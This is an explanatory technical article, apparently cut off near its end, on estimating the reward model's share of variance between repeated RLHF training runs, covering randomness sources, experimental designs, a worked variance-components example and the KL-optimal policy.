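# How much of the difference between repeated RLHF runs comes from the reward model

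## The stages of RLHF and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any response with a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. RLHF suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as a helpful tone or a sensible refusal. It became widely known when OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022.

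Training involves many random choices, most of them drawn from a generator that starts from one number, the seed. If a developer reruns RLHF with the same recipe (the data, code and settings) but a different seed, the second policy will answer some prompts differently, possibly including prompts from a safety test. Part of the difference may come from the reward model, since its training also involves chance, and part from the reinforcement learning that follows. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the recipe from tests of one trained model has to know how large these parts are.

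### Three stages and two formulas

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduces an early OpenAI pipeline that trains models to summarise Reddit posts. It gives the settings in unusual detail, which makes the pipeline a convenient example.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a pretrained language model to imitate human demonstrations, here 116,722 summaries, by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word).

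The second stage trains the reward model. Huang and colleagues start it as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, the reward head, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a score. They go once through 92,858 preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, and the loss for a reward model $r_\phi$ is

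$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first response. The loss falls as the chosen responses score further above the rejected ones.

This formula uses only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. This does little harm to the policy, because the constant shifts the scores of all answers to the prompt equally. Responses unlike any that people compared are a bigger problem, and a policy in training can produce many of them. The loss doesn't directly constrain their scores, which therefore depend partly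 on chance in the reward model's training.

In the third stage the policy starts from the SFT model, generates responses to prompts and receives scores for them from the reward model. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

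Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the SFT model's. The KL penalty, with coefficient β, keeps the policy near its starting point. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05. They optimise the objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and train for a million sampled responses, or about 8.6 passes through the prompts.

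PPO also needs a value model, which predicts the final score while a response is still incomplete. Huang and colleagues initialize it with the reward model's weights. In a pipeline like theirs, changing the reward model changes both the scores and the value model's starting point, so an experiment that swaps reward models measures the combined effect.

### What chance draws and what people choose

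The table lists where chance enters. An "ordinary rerun" here keeps the SFT checkpoint and preference data but repeats the later stages with a new seed.

| Source of chance | Where it enters | In an ordinary rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed of the starting checkpoint | Before the first stage | Stays the same |
| Order of the demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Stays the same |
| Sample of preference pairs | Reward-model training | Stays the same |
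| Initial weights of the reward head | Reward-model training | Changes |
| Order of the preference pairs | Reward-model training | Changes |
| Order of the prompts | Reinforcement learning | Changes |
| Sampled responses | Reinforcement learning | Changes |
| Rounding in GPU arithmetic | Every stage | Can change even with the same seed |

The effects of random sampling compound during training because the policy learns from its own responses. Huang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, so the policy draws each token at random, picking likelier tokens more often. When it produces an unusual response early in training, the update based on that response's score changes the weights that generate every later response.

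Details of the training recipe can add or remove sources of randomness. Some developers train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, part of which starts out random. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed determined the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data, while the corpus, the hyperparameters and the number of steps stayed identical. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would be another source, but Huang and colleagues disable it because it makes PPO's probability calculations unreliable.

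Hyperparameters such as the learning rate, β, the batch size and the number of steps do not belong in the table, because people choose them as part of the recipe. Two runs with β at 0.05 and 0.1 will probably behave differently, but counting that difference as chance would inflate the estimate of how much runs of the same recipe vary.

Chance and the developer's choices overlap a little. The sampling temperature is a hyperparameter that controls how random the sampling is. Developers sometimes choose the seed too. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, notes that getting the best final performance out of post-training (all the training after pretraining) takes several seeds. A model that a developer picked this way is the best of several runs, so a single new run of the same recipe would tend to do worse on whatever measure the developer used to pick it.

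### Narrow and broad reward-model randomness

In the narrow sense, "another reward model" is one trained from the same base model and preference data with a new fine-tuning seed, so the reward head starts from different weights and the preference pairs arrive in a different order. In the broad sense, it is one whose base model comes from a new pretraining seed or whose preference pairs are a new sample.

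Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, changing only the seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. Reward models from the same pretrained copy differ in the narrow sense, and those from different copies differ in the broad sense. As an example of new preference data, they cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate splits of one preference dataset.

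An ordinary rerun reuses the pretrained model and the preference data, because pretraining again costs far more than fine-tuning again, and a new preference sample means paying people to compare more responses. Many reruns also reuse the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward-model step as "training or selection", since a developer can download a public reward model. If someone then repeats only the reinforcement learning, every run has the same reward model. The reward model therefore contributes nothing to the spread between runs, and the experiment can't show what another reward model would have done.

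If a rerun goes back further than usual and repeats supervised fine-tuning, the effects of the reward model and the policy are harder to separate, because both start from the new SFT model and a single random draw changes both. A new pretraining seed causes the same problem when the reward model and policy share a base model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this in their summarisation experiments by using a separate, public T5 model as the policy, so their seeds changed only the reward model.

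A company that repeats its own recipe faces only the narrow kind of variation. A second laboratory that follows the same written procedure with its own base model and annotators also faces the broad kind.

### GPU arithmetic and deterministic training

Fixing every seed does not guarantee the same model. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its value. If a computer rounds every step to BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. A GPU splits long sums among many processing units and can combine the pieces in a different order each time. The errors are tiny, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit in the initial weights led to very different final models.

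The same prompt can produce different text from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab argued, in a post that Simon Willison excerpted, that this usually happens because a server processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects how the GPU splits up its sums. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) add in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* that outputs can also change with the number of GPUs that share a model, even when the model always picks the most likely token. Weight updates vary too, because processing units add their results to a shared total in no fixed order, as DeepSeek describes in its *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026).

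Reinforcement learning is more exposed to numerical differences than ordinary training because it usually runs one program to generate responses and another to update the weights. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the two programs can compute different probabilities for the same token, in which case training optimises something slightly different from the written objective.

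Developers can remove most of this variation, at a price. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, document such a mode for verl, a software library for reinforcement learning on language models. By default, they warn, two verl runs with identical configurations can produce different reward curves. In the documentation as updated in June 2026, the mode acts on five layers:

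- The training code uses deterministic operations and seeds all its random generators.
- Every worker process receives the same determinism settings.
- Generation no longer depends on which requests share a batch, and each request gets its own seed.
- Requests have a fixed priority and a fixed rule for choosing a server.
- The reward model scores one response at a time.

The mode typically lowers throughput by 10–30% when training uses no reward model and can lower it much further when training uses one, so Hu and colleagues advise leaving it off in production. It also does not work for agents that call outside tools over several turns, because the tools' response times vary, which changes the order in which requests arrive. Other groups report similar success on simpler workloads. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two independent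 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that produced identical curves, with generation about 34% slower on average. DeepSeek built deterministic routines for its whole training pipeline.

A deterministic mode makes a run with a given seed repeatable, but it doesn't reduce the spread between seeds. It is useful to an experimenter who wants to hold the policy seed (the seed of the reinforcement-learning stage) fixed and change only the reward model. Two such runs use the same prompts and can begin with the same responses, but the reward models score those responses differently, so after the first update the runs sample from different policies.

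### Reward models in current post-training

Reward now commonly comes from programs as well as from learned reward models. The RLHF Book places RLHF within preference tuning, which is one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs tests on the code. A fixed checker has no training seed, so differences between runs must come from the policy and its training.

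Open-ended tasks rarely allow such a check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) states that preference-based reward models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. A third option is to have a language model grade responses using a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the model judges a response against each criterion and the system combines the judgements into one score.

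When the grader is a model, its training seed can again affect the results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader goes through its own reinforcement learning before it is used to train a policy, so a different seed could produce a different grader. DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped the conventional scalar reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy network itself acts as the grader, and they train both abilities together, so there is no separate reward model to hold fixed. Direct preference optimisation also has no separate reward model, because it trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

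### The question

When there is a separate reward model, its share of the difference between runs is well defined only for a specific, measurable behaviour. One example is the fraction of a fixed set of harmful requests that the policy refuses. The between-run variance is then the variance in this fraction across many policies trained from the same recipe with different seeds.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from reinforcement learning, distinguishes the spread between repeated runs from two others that people easily confuse with it: the variation between successive checkpoints of one run, and the noise from testing on a limited number of prompts. A reward model could matter a great deal for the length of answers and hardly at all for refusals, and its share may also be larger when the reward models differ in the broad sense. Once the behaviour and the sense of randomness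 are specified, the question is what share of the between-run variance in that behaviour would vanish if every run used the same reward model.

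## How a share of the variance is defined and estimated

Write $Y$ for the behaviour that a tester measures in a finished policy, for example the percentage of a fixed set of harmful requests that it answers unsafely. With the rest of the recipe held constant, $Y$ depends on two independent random draws, the reward model $R$ and the policy seed $P$. The law of total variance splits the between-run variance into two terms:

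$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R]\big) + \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid R)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R]$ is the average behaviour of all the policies that the recipe could produce from one reward model. The first term measures how much this average changes from one reward model to the next. The second term is the variance that remains among policies trained on the same reward model, averaged over reward models. The reward model's variance share is the first term divided by the total:

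$$S_R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_R(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

$S_R$ is the share of the variance that would vanish, on average, if every run used the same reward model. The standard deviation would fall by a smaller proportion. If $S_R$ were 75%, using the same reward model would remove three quarters of the variance but only half of the standard deviation.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to reward functions that a language model writes as code. They point out that runs with one seed held fixed only approximate the two terms, and they add a crossed experiment to estimate the terms directly.

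### The interaction between reward model and policy seed

The second term combines two effects. A policy seed might raise the rate of unsafe replies whatever the reward model, or it might do so only with one particular reward model. The two-way random-effects model separates them:

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + r_i + p_j + (rp)_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

The index $i$ stands for the reward model, $j$ for the policy seed and $k$ for repeated measurements of the same trained policy. The overall mean is $\mu$, and the other terms vary independently around zero with variances $\sigma_R^2$, $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_{RP}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, called variance components. The effects are called random because the reward models in the experiment are a sample of those the recipe could have produced, and the question is about all of them.

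The last component, $\sigma_e^2$, is evaluation noise and does not belong to the between-run variance. The share is therefore

$$S_R = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_{RP}^2}.$$

The interaction term $\sigma_{RP}^2$ appears only in the denominator. Fixing the reward model does not remove it, because each new policy seed still makes a new pairing with that reward model.

In RLHF the interaction $\sigma_{RP}^2$ could easily be larger than $\sigma_P^2$. Runs that share a policy seed but use different reward models soon sample from different policies, so most of the seed's effect is specific to its pairing with a reward model. A small $\sigma_P^2$ is therefore not evidence that chance in reinforcement learning is unimportant, because much of that chance may be included in $\sigma_{RP}^2$.

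### What four experimental designs can identify

| Design | What the experimenter trains | Variance components it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All seeds changed together | A new reward model and a new policy seed for every run | Only the total, $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_P^2+\sigma_{RP}^2$ |
| One source at a time | Several reward models with one policy seed, or several policy seeds on one reward model | $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{RP}^2$, or $\sigma_P^2+\sigma_{RP}^2$ |
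| Nested | Several policies on each of several reward models, always with new policy seeds | $\sigma_R^2$, and the sum $\sigma_P^2+\sigma_{RP}^2$ |
| Crossed | Every combination of several reward models and several policy seeds | $\sigma_R^2$, $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_{RP}^2$, once evaluation noise is known |

Changing all the seeds together shows how much runs differ but not why, however many runs the developer can afford.

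Experimenters often vary one source at a time. *Signal and Noise* (2025), for instance, estimates the effects of the random seed and of the data order on language models from separate sets of training runs. But the variance within each set includes the whole interaction as well as the effect of the source that varies. It also depends on what the experimenter held fixed, because policies may vary more under one reward model than under another. One can estimate $\sigma_R^2$ by subtracting the variance with one reward model fixed from the variance with everything changed. This works only if the fixed reward model is typical, and the difference is noisier than either estimate.

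A nested design is enough to estimate the reward model's share, since its two estimates match the two terms of the law of total variance. The crossed design adds only a test of whether a policy seed has the same effect across reward models, which matters to a developer who hopes to find a good seed and reuse it.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) looked for good seeds of this kind in image generators. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. They crossed 10 seeds for the initial weights with 15 combinations of data order and training noise. The same initial weights could rank among the best three with one combination and among the worst three with another. The initial weights with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 combinations, so the interaction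 was substantial.

### A worked example with nine policies

Suppose a developer trains three reward models from the same base model and preference data, with different fine-tuning seeds. The developer then trains three policies against each reward model, using the same three policy seeds each time, and measures the percentage of unsafe replies once per policy. The numbers below are invented.

| | Policy seed 1 | Policy seed 2 | Policy seed 3 | Mean |
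|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward model B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Reward model C | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 |

The first step is to compute three mean squares, each a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that can vary independently).

- **Reward models:** the squared distances of the row means from 5.33 add up to 8.67. Each row mean covers three policies, so the sum of squares is 3 × 8.67 = 26. Dividing by 2 degrees of freedom gives 13.
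- **Policy seeds:** the same calculation on the column means gives a sum of squares of 2 and a mean square of 1.
- **Residual:** the nine values have a total sum of squares of 36 around the overall mean. Rows and columns account for 28 of it, which leaves 8. Dividing by 4 degrees of freedom gives 2.

A mean square for rows is large partly because rows differ and partly because of the residual scatter. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the expected values. For a 3 × 3 grid with one measurement per cell they become

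$$\mathbb{E}[MS_R] = 3\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_{res}^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[MS_P] = 3\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_{res}^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[MS_{res}] = \sigma_{res}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{res}^2 = \sigma_{RP}^2 + \sigma_e^2$, because a single measurement per policy cannot separate the interaction from evaluation noise. Solving for the components gives

$$\hat\sigma_R^2 = \frac{13-2}{3} = 3.67, \qquad \hat\sigma_P^2 = \frac{1-2}{3} = -0.33, \qquad \hat\sigma_{res}^2 = 2.$$

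An estimate of a variance can be negative, although the variance itself cannot, if the column means happen to lie closer together than expected from the residual scatter alone. Researchers commonly report such an estimate as zero, as Reveron-Fonseca (2026) does in *Memory or a Clock?*. The reward model's share is then 3.67 / (3.67 + 0 + 2), or 65%, with evaluation noise still in the denominator.

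Other reasonable calculations give slightly different answers. Leaving the negative estimate in the sum raises the share to 69%, as does analysing the grid as a nested design, which ignores that the columns share seeds. Statisticians call such shares intraclass correlations. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing several versions and comparing them, since near-equal values suggest that the columns do not differ systematically. The values for this grid are close enough to suggest that the policy seeds have no consistent effect of their own.

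### How uncertain the 65% is

The ratio of the reward-model mean square to the residual mean square is $F = 13/2 = 6.5$. If reward models made no difference, a ratio at least this large would occur with probability 0.055 on 2 and 4 degrees of freedom, so the usual 5% test would not detect an effect of the reward model.

An interval for the share makes the uncertainty plainer. Let $\theta = \sigma_R^2/\sigma_{res}^2$. For normally distributed effects, $F/(1+3\theta)$ follows the F distribution with 2 and 4 degrees of freedom, and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.0255 to 10.65. Solving for $\theta$ at the two ends gives

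$$\theta_{low} = \frac{6.5/10.65 - 1}{3} \approx -0.13, \qquad \theta_{high} = \frac{6.5/0.0255 - 1}{3} \approx 85.$$

The lower value is negative, so it is set to zero. If the policy-seed component is zero, the share is $\theta/(1+\theta)$, so the 95% interval from nine complete RLHF runs would be 0% to about 99%.

Adding policy seeds to the same three reward models would not make the estimated share much more precise. Ionan, Polley and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of confidence interval methods for an intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC)*, simulated a similar problem from medicine, in which 3 laboratories each measure the same 48 samples. The true share of the variance due to the samples was 70%, and in one setting differences between laboratories made up nearly all the rest. Even with 144 measurements, the 95% intervals for the share were about 76 percentage points wide on average,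 because three laboratories give little information about how much laboratories vary. With 6 laboratories and 96 samples, the width fell to about 52 points.

Suppose the developer trained ten reward models, with three policies on each in a nested design, and again found $F = 6.5$ and a share of 65%. The interval would then run from about 30% to 88%, which is much more informative but requires training thirty policies.

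These calculations also assume that the effects are roughly normal. Ionan and colleagues found that none of their methods worked well when the data were far from normal and one factor had few levels. Training runs can violate this assumption badly. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeatedly trained an agent that operates websites to click a particular filter on a job site. About 60% of the runs clustered around a success rate of 80%, and the others around 9%. Their test could not detect the second cluster with five runs, and even with ten the evidence for it was modest (p = 0.07).

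### Why one-at-a-time shares can exceed 100%

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much chance affects the pretraining of small language models. They trained five 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens in each of three conditions, and compared the models' loss on a fixed validation set.

| What differed between the five models | Standard deviation of the loss | Variance as a percentage of the first row |
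|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 | 100% |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 | 86% |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 77% |

The two separate percentages add up to 163%. Hardware and evaluation noise are unlikely to explain this, because Kim and colleagues trained on hardware set up to give bitwise identical results and scored every model on the same text.

The interaction can explain the excess. If $A$ stands for the initial weights and $B$ for the data order, varying only $A$ gives $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_{AB}^2$ and varying only $B$ gives $\sigma_B^2+\sigma_{AB}^2$. Their sum counts the interaction twice, so the excess over 100% estimates the interaction's share. Taken at face value, these figures give 63% for the interaction, 23% for the initial weights alone and 14% for the data order alone.

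If a training process were so sensitive that any change to the initial weights or the data order produced an unrelated result, varying either one alone would reproduce all of the variance. Their shares would add up to 200%, although neither had any consistent effect. Kim and colleagues interpret their result along these lines, citing earlier work in which a small instability was enough to produce most of the variance in the final loss.

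With only five models per condition, the results are compatible with either a large interaction between the two sources or none. For five normally distributed values, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the interval for the 0.0082 estimate is 0.005 to 0.024. If the two sources mattered equally and did not interact, each alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.0058, which is well within the uncertainty of both measurements.

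Dufour and colleagues have stronger evidence, from 24 or 25 image generators per condition. The standard deviation of the FID was 0.438 when all three of their sources varied, 0.336 when only the noise in the training loss varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights did, and 0.221 when only the data order did. They report the last three as 77%, 67% and 51% of the full spread, which are ratios of standard deviations. The ratios of variances are 59%, 45% and 25%, which still add up to 129%. Here the crossed grid confirms that initial weights interact with the other sources.

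In the figures from Kim and colleagues, varying the initial weights alone produces 86% of the variance, while holding them fixed removes only 23%. RLHF studies would have the same ambiguity. An experiment that varied only the reward model would give the first kind of number, which can far exceed $S_R$ when the interaction is large.

### Subtracting evaluation noise

If a policy samples its responses, its measured rate of unsafe replies will vary somewhat from test to test. In a grid with one test per policy, this noise is part of the residual. The noise does not bias the estimate of $\sigma_R^2$, because the formula subtracts the residual mean square, but it inflates the denominator, which makes the reward model's share look too small.

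The direct remedy is to test every trained policy several times on the same prompts, with a new sampling seed each time. The variance between repeated tests of one policy, averaged over all policies, estimates $\sigma_e^2$. If each cell of the grid is the average of $K$ tests, subtracting $\sigma_e^2/K$ from the residual leaves the interaction.

When there is only one test, a formula gives a rough estimate of the noise variance. If a policy gives one independently sampled response to each of $n$ prompts and its unsafe rate is $q$, the noise variance is at most $q(1-q)/n$. It is smaller if some prompts almost always get an unsafe response and others almost never do. In the worked example, the average unsafe rate is 5.33%. With 500 prompts, the noise variance would be about 1 squared percentage point, which is half the residual variance of 2. Removing it raises the reward model's share from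 65% to 3.67 / 4.67, or 79%. With 250 prompts, noise could account for the whole residual, and the estimated share would be 100%.

The effect of evaluation noise depends heavily on how the tester reports the result. Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 small reinforcement-learning agents to find an object in a grid world and tested each agent three more times. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds in the final success rate for agents with a memory, and 37% for agents without one. For a yes/no verdict on whether an agent with a memory had learned the task, the noise share was 76%, and repeated tests changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents. A pass/fail safety verdict could be similarly likely to change between tests when a policy's rate is near the threshold.

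Repeated tests on the same prompts miss some sources of noise. If the claim is about harmful requests in general, the choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. Reveron-Fonseca had the same problem with the maps used to test the agents, and concluded that claims about new maps need more maps rather than more seeds. Scores also fluctuate between successive checkpoints of one run, so *Signal and Noise* averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints before comparing runs. The average is steadier, but it describes a typical late checkpoint, while a safety evaluation usually concerns the one the developer releases.

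Training again with identical seeds measures the effect of nondeterministic hardware. Dufour and colleagues did this 24 times and found a standard deviation of 0.047, which puts the hardware's share at about 1% of the variance between ordinary reruns. Sahu and Pandey, by contrast, found a large residual when they crossed three batches of training data with eight training seeds, even though repeated tests of a trained model gave identical results. They attribute the residual to run-to-run nondeterminism, but because they trained only once per combination, it also includes the interaction between data and seed. Separating the two would require a second run of each combination.

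### What the share depends on

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to one behaviour, one scale and one way of varying the sources.

The reward model's share of the variance can depend greatly on which behaviour is measured. Dufour and colleagues scored the same images from the same 25 generators with several metrics. For FID, the standard deviation from retraining a generator was 3.2 times the standard deviation from drawing new images from it. The ratio was 4.8 when they computed the distance from another network's image features. It was about 1 for precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and only 0.28 for recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real images the generator reproduces. There is no reason to expect the shares for refusals, answer length and factual errors to agree more closely across RLHF runs.

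The scale determines what counts as an interaction. Suppose a policy seed doubles the odds of an unsafe reply. This raises the rate from 1% to about 2% with one reward model, and from 10% to about 18% with another. On the log-odds scale, $\log(q/(1-q))$, the seed has the same effect with both reward models, so there is no interaction. In percentage points, the effect is about eight times as large with the second reward model, which counts as an interaction. The choice of scale makes little difference in the worked grid, where the share is 65% for rates and 69% for log-odds, but it would matter more if the rates spanned a wider range. Rates suit a tester who cares about the number of unsafe replies users will see. Log-odds suit comparisons between rare and common behaviours, but they are undefined for a policy that gave no unsafe replies in the test.

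A source that varies more widely gets a larger share of the variance. On the job-site task, Sahu and Pandey found that the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.36 between runs when each run had a fresh batch of training data. When the runs used different subsamples of one batch, the standard deviation was 0.18, so the variance was a quarter as large, and no run failed almost completely. The share also depended on the difficulty of the task. The data batch accounted for about 16–22% of the variance on two easier tasks and 48% on the job-site task, although estimates from three batches are very uncertain.

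For reward models, the corresponding choice is between the narrow and broad senses of randomness. In the worked grid, halving the standard deviation of the reward-model effect would reduce the reward model's share from 65% to 31%, and doubling it would raise the share to 88%, with the effect of the policy seeds unchanged. A share measured only across fine-tuning seeds therefore does not apply to reward models that differ in the broad sense.

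## What theory predicts when the reward model changes

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which lets one calculate how a difference between two reward models would affect the policies trained on them if training reached the optimum. Most of the policy seed's influence arises because real training stops before that point.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt $x$ and write $\pi_0$ for the starting model, which is the SFT model in the pipeline described earlier. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit inside one expectation:

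$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The last denominator becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

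$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret $\pi_0$ as a prior belief about what to write and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence that updates it.

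When one compares two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

Full training therefore shifts the log-odds of the two responses by their reward difference divided by β. If a developer retrains the reward model and keeps $\pi_0$ and β the same, only the last term changes, so

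$$\mathrm{Var}_R\Big(\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\Big) = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_R\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big).$$

Halving β quadruples the variance. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 22,000.

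The per-prompt constant that the reward model's loss leaves undetermined also cancels in $\pi^*$, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They also solve the formula for the reward, which equals β times $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so two reward models have the same optimal policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. Score differences within a prompt, not raw scores, therefore measure how much two reward models disagree in ways that affect the policy. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling them all is equivalent to halving β.

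### An unsafe reply under two reward models

Suppose the starting model gives an unsafe reply to some prompt 1% of the time and a safe one otherwise. One reward model scores the unsafe reply 1.0 below the safe one, and a second, trained with a different seed, scores it 0.5 below. The logistic formula used in reward-model training converts these gaps into predictions that 73% and 62% of people would prefer the safe reply. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, so they would get the same score on it in an accuracy test.

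The starting odds of an unsafe reply are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. At β = 0.25, the first reward model multiplies these odds by $e^{-4}$ and the second by $e^{-2}$. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| β | Unsafe rate, gap of 1.0 | Unsafe rate, gap of 0.5 | Ratio of the odds | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.61% | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 0.14% | 7.4 | 0.12 |
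| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 0.007% | 148 | 0.007 |

As β falls, the ratio of the odds grows quickly, but the difference in percentage points shrinks because both reward models push the unsafe rate towards zero. The $1/\beta^2$ rule applies to log-odds, so a tester who measures rates could find that a lower β makes the policies more alike.

That changes if the reward models disagree about which reply is better. If a third reward model scored the unsafe reply 0.5 higher than the safe one, the unsafe rate would be 6.9% at β = 0.25 and 60% at β = 0.1.

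A real policy can produce many different unsafe replies with different scores, and the exponential gives the highest-scoring ones extra weight. Suppose all safe replies score 0, while unsafe replies average −1.0 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.25 the log-odds of an unsafe reply then shift by

$$-\frac{1.0}{0.25} + \frac{0.5^2}{2\times 0.25^2} = -4 + 2 = -2,$$

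so the unsafe rate is 0.14%, the same as if every unsafe reply scored −0.5. The $1/\beta^2$ rule is exact for a pair of responses but only approximate for a whole category, where reward models can also differ in how widely they spread their scores.

### Why rare behaviours are the most exposed

For a rare behaviour, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the rate is multiplied by almost the whole factor $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The rate of a common behaviour has less room to grow. If a reply starts at 50% and two reward models score it 0.5 and 1.0 above the alternative, its rates at β = 0.25 are 88% and 98%, a ratio of only 1.1. A small shift in the log-odds changes the rate by the most percentage points near 50%, so rare behaviours are the most exposed only in relative terms. Relative changes matter for a serious harm because a deployed model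 may answer millions of requests.

An error in the reward model can also more easily turn a rare reply into a common one when β is small. If a reply starts at odds of one in a million, a reward advantage of $\beta\ln(10^6)$, or 13.8β, makes it as likely as all the alternatives combined. At β = 0.1, that advantage is 1.4.

The reward model is also more likely to misjudge rare replies, because the preference data contain few of them. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, annotators compare pairs of responses sampled from the SFT model. If that model gives an unsafe reply to a prompt 1% of the time, only about 2% of the pairs for that prompt contain one. The rest of the data affect the score of an unsafe reply only through what the reward model generalises from other responses.

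### A converged policy owes nothing to its seed

The optimum depends on the starting model, the reward model and β, but not on the prompt order or the responses sampled during training. If every run reached the optimum, two policies trained on the same reward model would give every response the same probability, even if their weights differed. The variance components $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_{RP}^2$ would then both be zero, and the reward model's share would be 100% for any behaviour that varied.

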